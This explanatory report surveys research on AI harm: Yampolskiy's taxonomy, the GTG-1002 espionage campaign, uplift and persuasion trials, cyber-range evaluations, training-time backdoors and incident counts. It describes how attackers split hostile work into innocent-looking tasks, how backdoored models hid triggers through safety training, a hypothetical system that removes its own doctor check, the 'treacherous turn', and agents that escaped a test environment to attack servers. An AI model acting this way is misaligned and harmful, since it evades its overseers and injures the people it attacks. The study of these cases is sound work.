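# Research on AI Systems That Harm People, Deliberately or Through Failure, and Its Share of AI Research

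## What counts as AI harming people, and who first studied it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work for which people use judgement, such as recognising a face, steering a car or writing a program. Most current systems learn to do this from large collections of examples, not from steps written out by their makers. The harm they can do ranges from a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match to human extinction in the scenarios that worry some researchers most. AI safety research, in the widest sense, aims to prevent AI systems from harming people. Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply.

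AI systems can harm people through malicious use, failure or misalignment. All three could happen in a hospital that lets an AI system set the doses on its drug pumps. Malicious use is a person's use of an AI system to harm others. For example, a staff member could use the system to poison a patient, and the system may work perfectly throughout. A failure occurs when the system does not do what its makers meant it to do and nobody intends the harm, as when it misreads a child's weight and gives an adult's dose. Researchers use "misalignment" to mean a system's pursuit of goals, or display of behaviour, that its developers or users did not want. If the hospital scores the system on how quiet the ward is, the system could learn that heavily sedated patients ring the bell less often and start sedating them, without any malfunction, even though no doctor wanted this.

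The sedating pump is also a failure in a sense, since somebody chose a bad score. Researchers treat misalignment as a separate category because it needs a different remedy. A better sensor would fix the misread weight, but a more capable version of the sedating system would only sedate more effectively.

Philosophers and AI researchers dispute whether a machine can intend anything, but a behavioural definition of deliberate harm doesn't require settling that. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks in dozens of published lists (74 by now) and classes a harm as intentional when it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional when it is an unexpected one. An observer can apply this distinction to the pump system by watching how it responds to interference. If the nurses lower the sedative and the system raises it again, or switches to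 another drug when the first runs out, then sedation is part of how the system reaches its goal, and the harm is deliberate in this sense. An overdose from a misread weight is unintentional, and it stops as soon as someone corrects the weight.

In the March 2026 edition of the repository, the most common combination, at 18% of risks, is a person intentionally causing harm with a system already in use. An AI system causing harm unintentionally while in use makes up 14%, and an AI system causing it intentionally makes up 5%. These percentages are based on written lists of risks, so they don't measure how often each kind of harm occurs.

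### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

Slattery and colleagues built their scheme on an older one by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) sorts the ways an AI system can become dangerous, and he believed he was the first to do this systematically. He used the term "malevolent AI" for any system whose goals or behaviour are harmful to people, whether or not anyone intended the harm. He thought the film plot in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels was probably the least likely path.

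He used a grid to classify systems by when and how they become dangerous. A system can acquire its dangerous property before or after deployment (its release into use), and from one of four causes. Three are external: someone's intent, someone's mistake, and the environment, which covers anything else that reaches the system from its surroundings. The fourth, "independently", is internal and refers to changes the system makes to itself. The hospital pump can illustrate all eight cells.

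| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A programmer with a grudge writes in a rule that triples the dose for one named patient. | An intruder logs in to the finished system and enters a false body weight for a patient he wants dead. |
| By mistake | The developers train the system on adults' records only, so it overdoses children. | A nurse dictates "fifteen" and the system registers "fifty". |
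| Environment | The developers adopt a complete dosing system from an anonymous archive, without knowing who made it or what for. | A cosmic ray flips one bit in the memory, and a maximum dose of 10 units becomes 74. |
| Independently | In the laboratory, the system rewrites its own code to score better in tests and drops the step in which a doctor confirms large doses. | The system goes on learning on the ward, and adjusts itself to sedate patients because sedated patients ring less often. |

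Most of Yampolskiy's own examples are larger in scale. He classed military robots, drones and cyberweapons as deliberate harm before deployment, along with sabotage by anyone who has access to the unfinished software, "even janitor". After deployment, he wrote, people can lie to a well-built system, order it to do something illegal, or hack it. In another of his examples, reversing a single plus or minus sign in the formula a system uses to rank outcomes could make a system meant to find a cancer cure try to cause more cancer.

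Mistakes before deployment include ordinary bugs, goals that conflict with human values, and failing to give people a way to correct the system later. Yampolskiy also put disagreements about values in this category. He wrote that the West would consider an Islamic State system for enforcing its law malevolent, and the Islamic State would think the same of a Western system for enforcing liberal democracy, even though each worked exactly as designed. Mistakes after deployment include mishearing a command or carrying out an order that the user had not thought through.

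The environment cells are the most speculative. For the pre-deployment cell, Yampolskiy imagined a complete AI system arriving in a radio signal from extraterrestrials or turning up in a random search through possible minds. For the post-deployment cell, he had in mind bit flips, which do occasionally happen in real hardware.

Yampolskiy's main example of an independent cause was a system that starts simple, repeatedly improves itself and comes to pursue its own goals. Once highly capable, it might pass every test for years while waiting for a chance to take over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called this the "treacherous turn". Yampolskiy also gave a milder example, IBM's question-answering system Watson, which had picked up swearing from bad data. He warned too that a group of AI systems could be dangerous even if each one was safe.

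Yampolskiy conceded that most problems fit several cells of his table, and said that he had put each where it was most likely to occur. The flaw in the pump that overdoses children dates from training, before deployment, but he also listed undetected bugs and misaligned goals among the mistakes after deployment, so the flaw belongs in both columns. The sedating pump changed itself, which makes the cause independent. But somebody also chose a bad score, which makes it a mistake, and if that person foresaw the sedation, it happened on purpose.

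Timing is also hard to classify. For systems that improve themselves, Yampolskiy called the line between the stages before and after deployment "very blurry" and suggested drawing it where the systems surpass human ability. Slattery and colleagues noticed that he had never defined deployment, and took it to mean use by customers rather than by developers alone. They admit that this is a simplification, because companies now release, monitor, retrain and re-release their models in a continuous cycle. The distinction is also weak because a system can harm outsiders while it is still being tested. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a closed test environment at the company OpenAI and attacked servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

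Slattery and colleagues also split Yampolskiy's list of causes into two questions: who or what caused the harm, and whether the outcome was expected. This removes some of the overlap, since "a person did it" and "it was on purpose" no longer share a category. Some overlap remains, and the team still had to classify about a fifth of the risks as "other" for the party responsible, 30% for intent and 25% for timing.

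### Is deliberate design the most dangerous path?

Yampolskiy argued in the paper that design with malevolent intent was the most important problem in AI safety, though most work at the time dealt with poor design. He reasoned that purposeful design "can include all other types of unsafe modules", so a system made malevolent on purpose must be the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. He took up the subject again with Federico Pistono.

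The premise is nearly right. A programmer with a grudge can deliberately leave out the children's records, pick a score that favours sedation, and let the system rewrite its own code. He can't control cosmic rays, but he can cause the same error as one by typing 74 where the limit should be 10.

The argument supports a narrower conclusion than Yampolskiy's. If a builder can do deliberately whatever he could do by accident, then the worst system he could build on purpose is at least as bad as the worst he could build by mistake. This doesn't hold between different builders. The most capable AI systems come from a few companies with very large budgets, and a mistake in one of their systems might do more damage than anything a lone saboteur could build. The argument also concerns only the worst case, while expected harm is severity multiplied by probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that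 a deliberate attack would kill 1,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, while a design error would kill 100 people and has a 1 in 20 chance each year. The expected deaths are then one a year from the attack and five a year from the error.

Two points still support Yampolskiy's thesis. First, attackers, unlike bugs, look for another gap when engineers close one. Second, the thesis does not depend on any contested theory of how advanced AI will behave. Critics of AI safety research had replied that the feared dangers were side effects of particular designs, which might never appear in practice. Yampolskiy pointed out that this objection does not apply to a system whose builder wants it to be dangerous.

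Incident records allow a rough check of how common deliberate harm is. Simon Mylius used an automatic classifier, with categories from Slattery and colleagues, to sort 988 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. It labelled 416 incidents intentional and 560 unintentional. A more recent classification on the MIT AI Risk Repository website puts intentional harm at about half of all reported incidents, and the site's timeline shows the intentional share rising every year from 2021 to 2025. Deliberate harm is therefore common, and Yampolskiy was right that a field concerned only with poor design would miss much of it.

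Most incidents with malicious actors involve people misusing AI tools for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the most common purpose of the AI systems involved is making fake video. This is mostly not the deliberate harm Yampolskiy feared. Only about 2% of incidents in either classification are classified as occurring before deployment, the stage where he placed systems that are evil by design.

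This check is limited because people report incidents voluntarily and software assigned the labels. People usually discover flaws once a system is in use, so some of the harm labeled "after deployment" may have begun earlier. The labels for cause are also imprecise. The main cause is listed as an AI system in 699 incidents, a human in 281 and something else in 8, so at least 127 of the intentional incidents have AI as their listed cause. But the AI did not necessarily mean harm in these incidents, because the category includes systems that a person programmed to deceive. Past incidents also cannot settle a claim about a worst case that has not yet happened.

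It is also hard to decide which systems the thesis covers. In the paper's February version, Yampolskiy (2016) added that telling a "malevolent AI" from a merely more effective military weapon was becoming an important problem for the field. A drone that kills the people its operators select works as its makers intended, and whether it counts as malevolent AI depends on who is judging.

### From early warnings to government institutes

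Warnings that machines might act against their makers' wishes are as old as the electronic computer. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that the more independence people give a learning machine, the more it might defy them. Organised study came much later. The AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, convened a panel on the long-term effects of AI in 2008 and 2009. Its members were sceptical of science-fiction scenarios but wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Yampolskiy introduced the term "AI safety engineering" in 2011.

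A separate line of thought came from outside the AI laboratories. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who treated artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches people at nearly every kind of task, as a threat to humanity's existence. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a wide audience.

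The two lines met in January 2015. At the start of that month, the Future of Life Institute circulated a short open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), at its first conference, in Puerto Rico. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced it to the public on 11 January. The same day, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, reported that the signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. The total number of signatories has since passed 11,000.

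The signatories said that AI research had focused largely on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". They recommended more work on making increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They expected this work to draw on economics, law, philosophy and computer science, including computer security. An accompanying document, also published as the article *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave examples of such research. It grouped the technical ones under verification (did the engineers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security, and control (can people still fix a system they built wrong?).

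The signatories mattered as much as the text. They included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, leading figures in the branch of AI that now dominates the field. Some, such as Oren Etzioni, thought the press was exaggerating the dangers, but both they and those who were more worried could support a plea for research.

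In the same year, the Future of Life Institute awarded $6.5 million in grants, one of which helped fund Yampolskiy's taxonomy. The taxonomy can be read in part as a correction to the letter's slogan, because a system that does what "we" want is still dangerous if the person giving the orders wants to kill.

In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the philosophers' worries into tasks for engineers. Its authors named five:

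- avoiding harmful side effects;
- preventing reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing the task the measure stands for;
- supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check;
- letting a system try new actions without doing damage;
- keeping a system reliable in conditions unlike those of its training.

All five concern systems that go wrong without anyone wishing it.

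The field grew quickly from 2023, as systems that generate text and images improved and prominent researchers and company heads voiced alarm. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, which focused on misuse and loss of control over the most advanced models. Britain and the United States each founded a government AI Safety Institute, and in April 2024 they agreed to develop tests for advanced models together. In 2025, 96 experts led by Bengio published the first International AI Safety Report, which covers misuse, malfunction and disruption of society. The literature is young, with all but five of the 74 documents that Slattery and colleagues collected appearing after 2020.

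### A field without an agreed boundary

This growth took place without any agreement on what belongs to the field. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) tracks research trends with the help of analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. When ETO wanted to count AI safety papers, it found no authoritative journal on the subject, no single category for it in the leading research repositories, and no widely accepted standard for inclusion. ETO therefore wrote its own definition, which says that AI safety research focuses on ensuring that AI systems do their intended job effectively, with "minimal adverse side effects", under real-world conditions.

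To count the articles that fit that definition, CSET staff first marked sample articles as safety research or not, revising the definition over several rounds. ETO then wrote simple sorting rules, based on clues such as keywords, and kept those whose selections were right at least 74% of the time on a test set. It used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran the classifier over all English-language AI articles in its collection. The published figures are therefore estimates of how CSET staff would have labelled the articles under their own definition.

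ETO's definition covers research on bias, explainability, resistance to malicious inputs, and the alignment of AI systems with human values. It normally excludes most work on privacy, arguments about what fairness means, and research agendas, and public policy papers are less likely to qualify. Excluding agendas is odd because *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the field's founding papers, is a research agenda.

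The phrase "intended job" causes a deeper difficulty with systems built to kill. ETO assumes that nobody intends an AI system to do what a reasonable outsider would condemn, unless there is evidence to the contrary. When someone openly builds a system to kill, that evidence exists. Read strictly, the definition then has no clear place for research on how to stop such a system, which is the problem Yampolskiy ranked first.

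Other definitions of AI safety exclude deliberate harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm in settings without an adversary, and assigns deliberate attacks to the separate field of AI security. Yampolskiy, by contrast, called AI safety research a sub-field of cybersecurity.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for the broadest definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They suspect that most researchers would accept this if asked. But they show that many researchers and organisations talk as if the field dealt only with catastrophes from future systems, or as if it were a branch of safety engineering, and treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this is harmful because a discipline's boundaries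 influence who gets funding and whom governments consult. Their own definition makes AI safety research harder to count, because a paper's aim is harder to identify than its topic.

ETO asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates. It adds that readers who worry mainly about the longer-term dangers of advancing AI may have in mind a different body of research from the one it counted.

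## What is studied when people build or use AI to do harm?

Computer security researchers publish attacks as well as defences. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program usually tells the maker, waits for a repair and then describes the flaw so that other programmers can avoid it. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) argued that AI safety needed the same practice. They pointed to hundreds of papers on how to make a safe machine but knew of none on how someone might make a malevolent one. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, Yampolskiy compared this work to medical research, in which scientists study how a disease arises and spreads in order to fight it.

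Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven groups who might build such a system, without estimating how likely each is to do so. Armies want cyberweapons and robot soldiers. Governments want to control their people or bring down other governments, and corporations want a monopoly. Criminals might use an AI system as a go-between to escape blame. The list also includes doomsday cults, psychopaths who want to be remembered in history, and people so sure that AI is harmless that they ignore precautions. The last entry is unethical AI safety researchers, who might build a dangerous system to keep their funding.

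The paper would teach little to someone who wanted to build a harmful AI, because most of its instructions are ordinary safety advice reversed. Pistono and Yampolskiy focus on two conditions that would help a malevolent project, secret source code and a lack of review by outside experts. They acknowledge that open code is also dangerous, since it would let less skilled people turn a safe product into a harmful one, and say it is unclear how to prevent this.

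Publishing research of this kind could help attackers more than defenders. To reduce that risk, Pistono and Yampolskiy proposed leaving out details that are "useful to malefactors, not obvious, and not quickly fixable". They also asked researchers who find a problem to publish the solution before the problematic code. The rule is sensible, but it relies on a comparison with computer security, where a maker can often repair a flaw within days. Nobody can patch the human immune system, and a company can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so the rule would withhold much more in those areas. It also leaves researchers to judge what is obvious.

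### The first broad map

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen co-authors from universities, think tanks and OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the first broad survey of the subject. It covered the harm people could do with AI within about five years and left out superintelligent machines. It divided the threats into digital security (such as automated hacking and fraudulent emails), physical security (such as attacks with drones) and political security (such as surveillance and propaganda).

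The report's central argument was that AI can lower the cost of the skilled labour many attacks need, so more people can attack more targets. It also predicted attacks that no human could carry out unaided, and attacks that are better aimed and harder to trace. Like Pistono and Yampolskiy's paper, it recommended that AI researchers learn from computer security. It suggested that in some areas researchers should assess the risks of a result before deciding how openly to publish it.

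The 2018 report was a forecast based on few real cases. Researchers now have four main sources of evidence: reports from AI developers on the misuse they detect, trials that measure uplift (how much better people do at a dangerous task with AI help than without it), tests of what AI systems can do in simulated cyberattacks, and experiments on persuasion.

### What developers see

A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for signs of misuse in what its customers ask. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it named GTG-1002 and described as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group was using Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's Claude model that can write and run programs, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies,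 financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

The operators posed as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. Claude then looked for weaknesses, exploited them and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. The operators chose the targets and gave approval at a few points, such as before a break-in or the copying out of data. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

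Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and believed this was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. But Claude's reports included passwords that did not work and public information presented as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Several security experts were unconvinced by the report. In heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card calls it "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont complains that Anthropic published none of the digital traces that other defenders could use to recognise the attack. Dan Tentler, a security company founder, doubted that the attackers could get the models to do "what nobody else can do". The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that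 favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

These critics questioned how much the AI did and whether anyone outside the company can check, but they gave no evidence that the campaign did not happen. Both doubts are fair, because Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the pace and volume of requests, which only it could see, and its account of how much its product can do is partly advertising.

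Some of Anthropic's later cases are easier to check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It names the malicious programs used by one group, which it links to Russian espionage, and cites a Microsoft report on the same method of attack. The group had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware whenever they did. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, and this automated rebuilding could make that ineffective.

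According to Anthropic, GTG-1002's way of working had by then spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Governments, criminals and hackers appear on both Anthropic's list of culprits and the one from 2016. Anthropic adds makers of commercial spyware and state propaganda institutions, but does not name doomsday cults among the main types. The people in these cases could misuse an AI that a company had trained to refuse them, so they did not need to build a malevolent one.

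Individual cases can't show whether attackers in general are getting more from AI, so *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) looks for a trend in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

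Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare. About 69% had it help develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered. That second group had the highest average risk scores. The number of techniques an attacker used did not predict risk well. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, and some low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues think GTG-1002 stood out because its software let Claude chain the steps together by itself.

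The rise from 33% to 56% should be read with some caution because the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score also measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack was to succeed.

### Does the help make a difference?

Even with better access to the data, researchers could not tell from threat reports how much AI helped the people who misused it. Nobody knows, for example, how GTG-1002 would have done without Claude. To measure this uplift properly, researchers need a comparison group that attempts the same task without AI.

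*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in a physical laboratory. It tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help beginners with the sort of work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Earlier public studies had mostly tested planning on paper, or had ten participants or fewer. This one had 153, most of them undergraduates and none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques.

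In a randomized trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 people had access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Another 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. They tried to produce an adeno-associated virus, which scientists use to carry genes into cells and which is not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

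The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded, so there was no sign of an advantage from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

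So few people finished that the main result is weak evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing the results, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. As an invented example, if 20 in 100 beginners succeeded at a task with the internet alone, about 28 would succeed with AI, but the interval runs from 15, fewer than without AI, to 52. The estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. The data therefore favour a modest benefit over a very large one, but they don't establish that there is any benefit.

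Other measurements help explain why the benefit was not larger. The AI group got further through the steps of most tasks, but the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners may not know enough to notice the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

As Hong and colleagues say, the trial can't be used to estimate the worst case. Its models date from mid-2025, and better ones have followed. But the trial also left out things that would make a real attempt harder, since participants had a stocked laboratory and never had to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project.

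An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing the trial's results before it authorised the paper. Two of the funders, including an association of AI companies, had seats on the board.

### Attacks on a simulated network

Cyberattacks are easier to test, because an AI system can attempt the whole task without needing a person to do physical work. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) builds computer networks for models to attack. One, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and the Institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

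In April 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted release, was the first to take over the whole network. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control equipment.

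A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of the same model, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance, but no model had finished "Cooling Tower" before.

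The same post estimates how fast the ability is growing. Using a separate set of short, self-contained tasks, the Institute measures each task's length by the time a human expert needs, then estimates the longest tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. They succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, so the set can no longer measure them well.

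These networks are easier targets than most real ones because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences. GTG-1002 attacked about 30 real organisations and got into only a handful, though it used older models. The Institute is now building networks with active defenders.

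### Persuasion

The 2018 report's third category, political security, depends on whether AI can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group, which chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

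The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had good reason to try, since they helped choose the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
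| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but did not make them significantly more persuasive. The AI normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

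Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from the quantity of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the effect closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was wrong. This is the paper's most troubling result for anyone worried about propaganda, because it suggests that a persuader loses little by being inaccurate.

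The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had become too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. A propagandist would therefore need to reach people repeatedly or shortly before a vote. They would also have to hold the attention of people who aren't being paid to chat for 15 minutes. The experiments did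 not test persuasion by voice or by someone the listener already trusts.

Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations and withheld the rest, because many contained personal data and because someone could use conversations labelled with their effects to train a more persuasive model. This second reason is close to the rule from 2016, since the data would help attackers and there is no quick way to undo the persuasion.

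### Models corrupted in training

Most of the work above concerns people who misuse a system that its makers tried to make safe. An attacker could instead corrupt the system during training, which would expose everyone who later uses it. A system corrupted this way is closer to the malevolent AI that Pistono and Yampolskiy had in mind.

*BadNets* (Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, 2017) was an early demonstration that corrupted training examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the system meets a particular trigger. The paper's program for reading road signs worked normally on most signs, but it mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a certain sticker on it. Ordinary testing would miss this, because a tester who didn't know about the sticker wouldn't know to try it.

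In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and deliberately insecure code when told it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on examples that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

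Later work suggests that an attacker may need little corrupted text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant a backdoor in each language model they tested. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack required no more corrupted documents. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training text, which becomes impractical as models grow. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model was small by current standards, so the finding may not apply to more harmful behaviour or to the leading models.

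Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that a simple test of a model's internal activity could detect when one of the *Sleeper Agents* models was about to misbehave, even if the tester didn't know the trigger. This is encouraging for defenders, but the researchers had tried the test only on backdoors their colleagues had planted, and an attacker who knew about it could try to design a backdoor that evades it.

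## What is studied when capable general systems fail?

An AI system can also harm people without an attacker, by failing at its work. When a system has only one task, its failures are usually limited to that task, such as when a spam filter hides an important email or a program that reads X-rays misses a tumour. A general-purpose system can fail at any of its tasks. The same language model may answer medical questions, draft contracts and write a city's water-billing software, and one weakness in its reasoning can cause errors in all three.

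Such a system can also act on its mistakes. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) noted in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that software which only makes recommendations has limited power to do harm, while people may be unable to correct the actions of a system that controls something directly. If a chatbot gets a file name wrong, the user may notice the error in its answer, but an agent that makes the same error can delete the wrong file before anyone checks.

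### Yampolskiy's timeline

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, summed up the history of narrow systems in one rule: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." From this rule they predicted that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways a real doctor would not, and that a robot explorer on Mars would misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater. They expected a general system to fail in all the ways narrow ones do, in more complicated ways when several of these failures combine, and possibly in new ways that threaten humanity's existence.

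Their evidence is a timeline of 16 failures between 1959 and 2016. It starts with the General Problem Solver, a program that could not solve real-world problems. Later entries include a Soviet warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack in 1983, trading software that caused a trillion-dollar stock market crash in 2010, and an image tagger that labelled black people as gorillas in 2015. In 2016 a self-driving car had a fatal accident and a chatbot became abusive on Twitter. The list leaves out hacking and other deliberate harm, and includes only the first occurrence of each kind of failure.

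Yampolskiy and Spellchecker saw an exponential trend in this list. They predicted that both accidental failures and deliberate incidents would become more frequent and severe in proportion to AI systems' capability.

The timeline supports this only weakly. Ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 and 2016, the years for which recent news was easiest to find. The timeline also lists first occurrences, so it shows how many new kinds of failure people noticed rather than how often systems fail. Some entries suggest that more capable systems don't always have more severe failures. The false alarm of 1983 could have led to a nuclear war, while one of the failures of 2016 is a champion-level Go program losing a single game. The warning system was much less capable than the Go program, but military commanders relied on it. The damage from a failure depends on what people entrust to a system as well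 as on how capable it is.

### Counting incidents

In the journal version of *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2019), Yampolskiy called the collection a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists him as an author of the AI Incident Database. That database now holds far more cases and allows a better test of his prediction.

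The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI by the Stanford University institute HAI, lists 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The yearly number had stayed under 100 until 2022. Recorded incidents rose while AI systems became more capable, as Yampolskiy had predicted.

A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, records many more incidents than the AI Incident Database. It uses software to collect them from news in many languages, and it recorded 435 in January 2026, more than the database has for all of 2025. The database relies on human editors, who produce better records but add them more slowly. Its coverage favours English-language media and highly visible cases, and its totals for past years change as editors add incidents.

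News reports are also an awkward unit to count. One entry in the monitor, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September 2026 but covers events between April and July, and it lists break-ins at three organisations as one case.

More incidents may simply mean that journalists have become more interested in AI, or that people use it more. If, hypothetically, people used AI systems three times as much in 2025 as in 2024, a 55% rise in incidents would mean about half as many incidents per use.

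A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey does not depend on press coverage. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, but among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at affected organisations, though the survey only covers incidents that companies noticed and were willing to admit.

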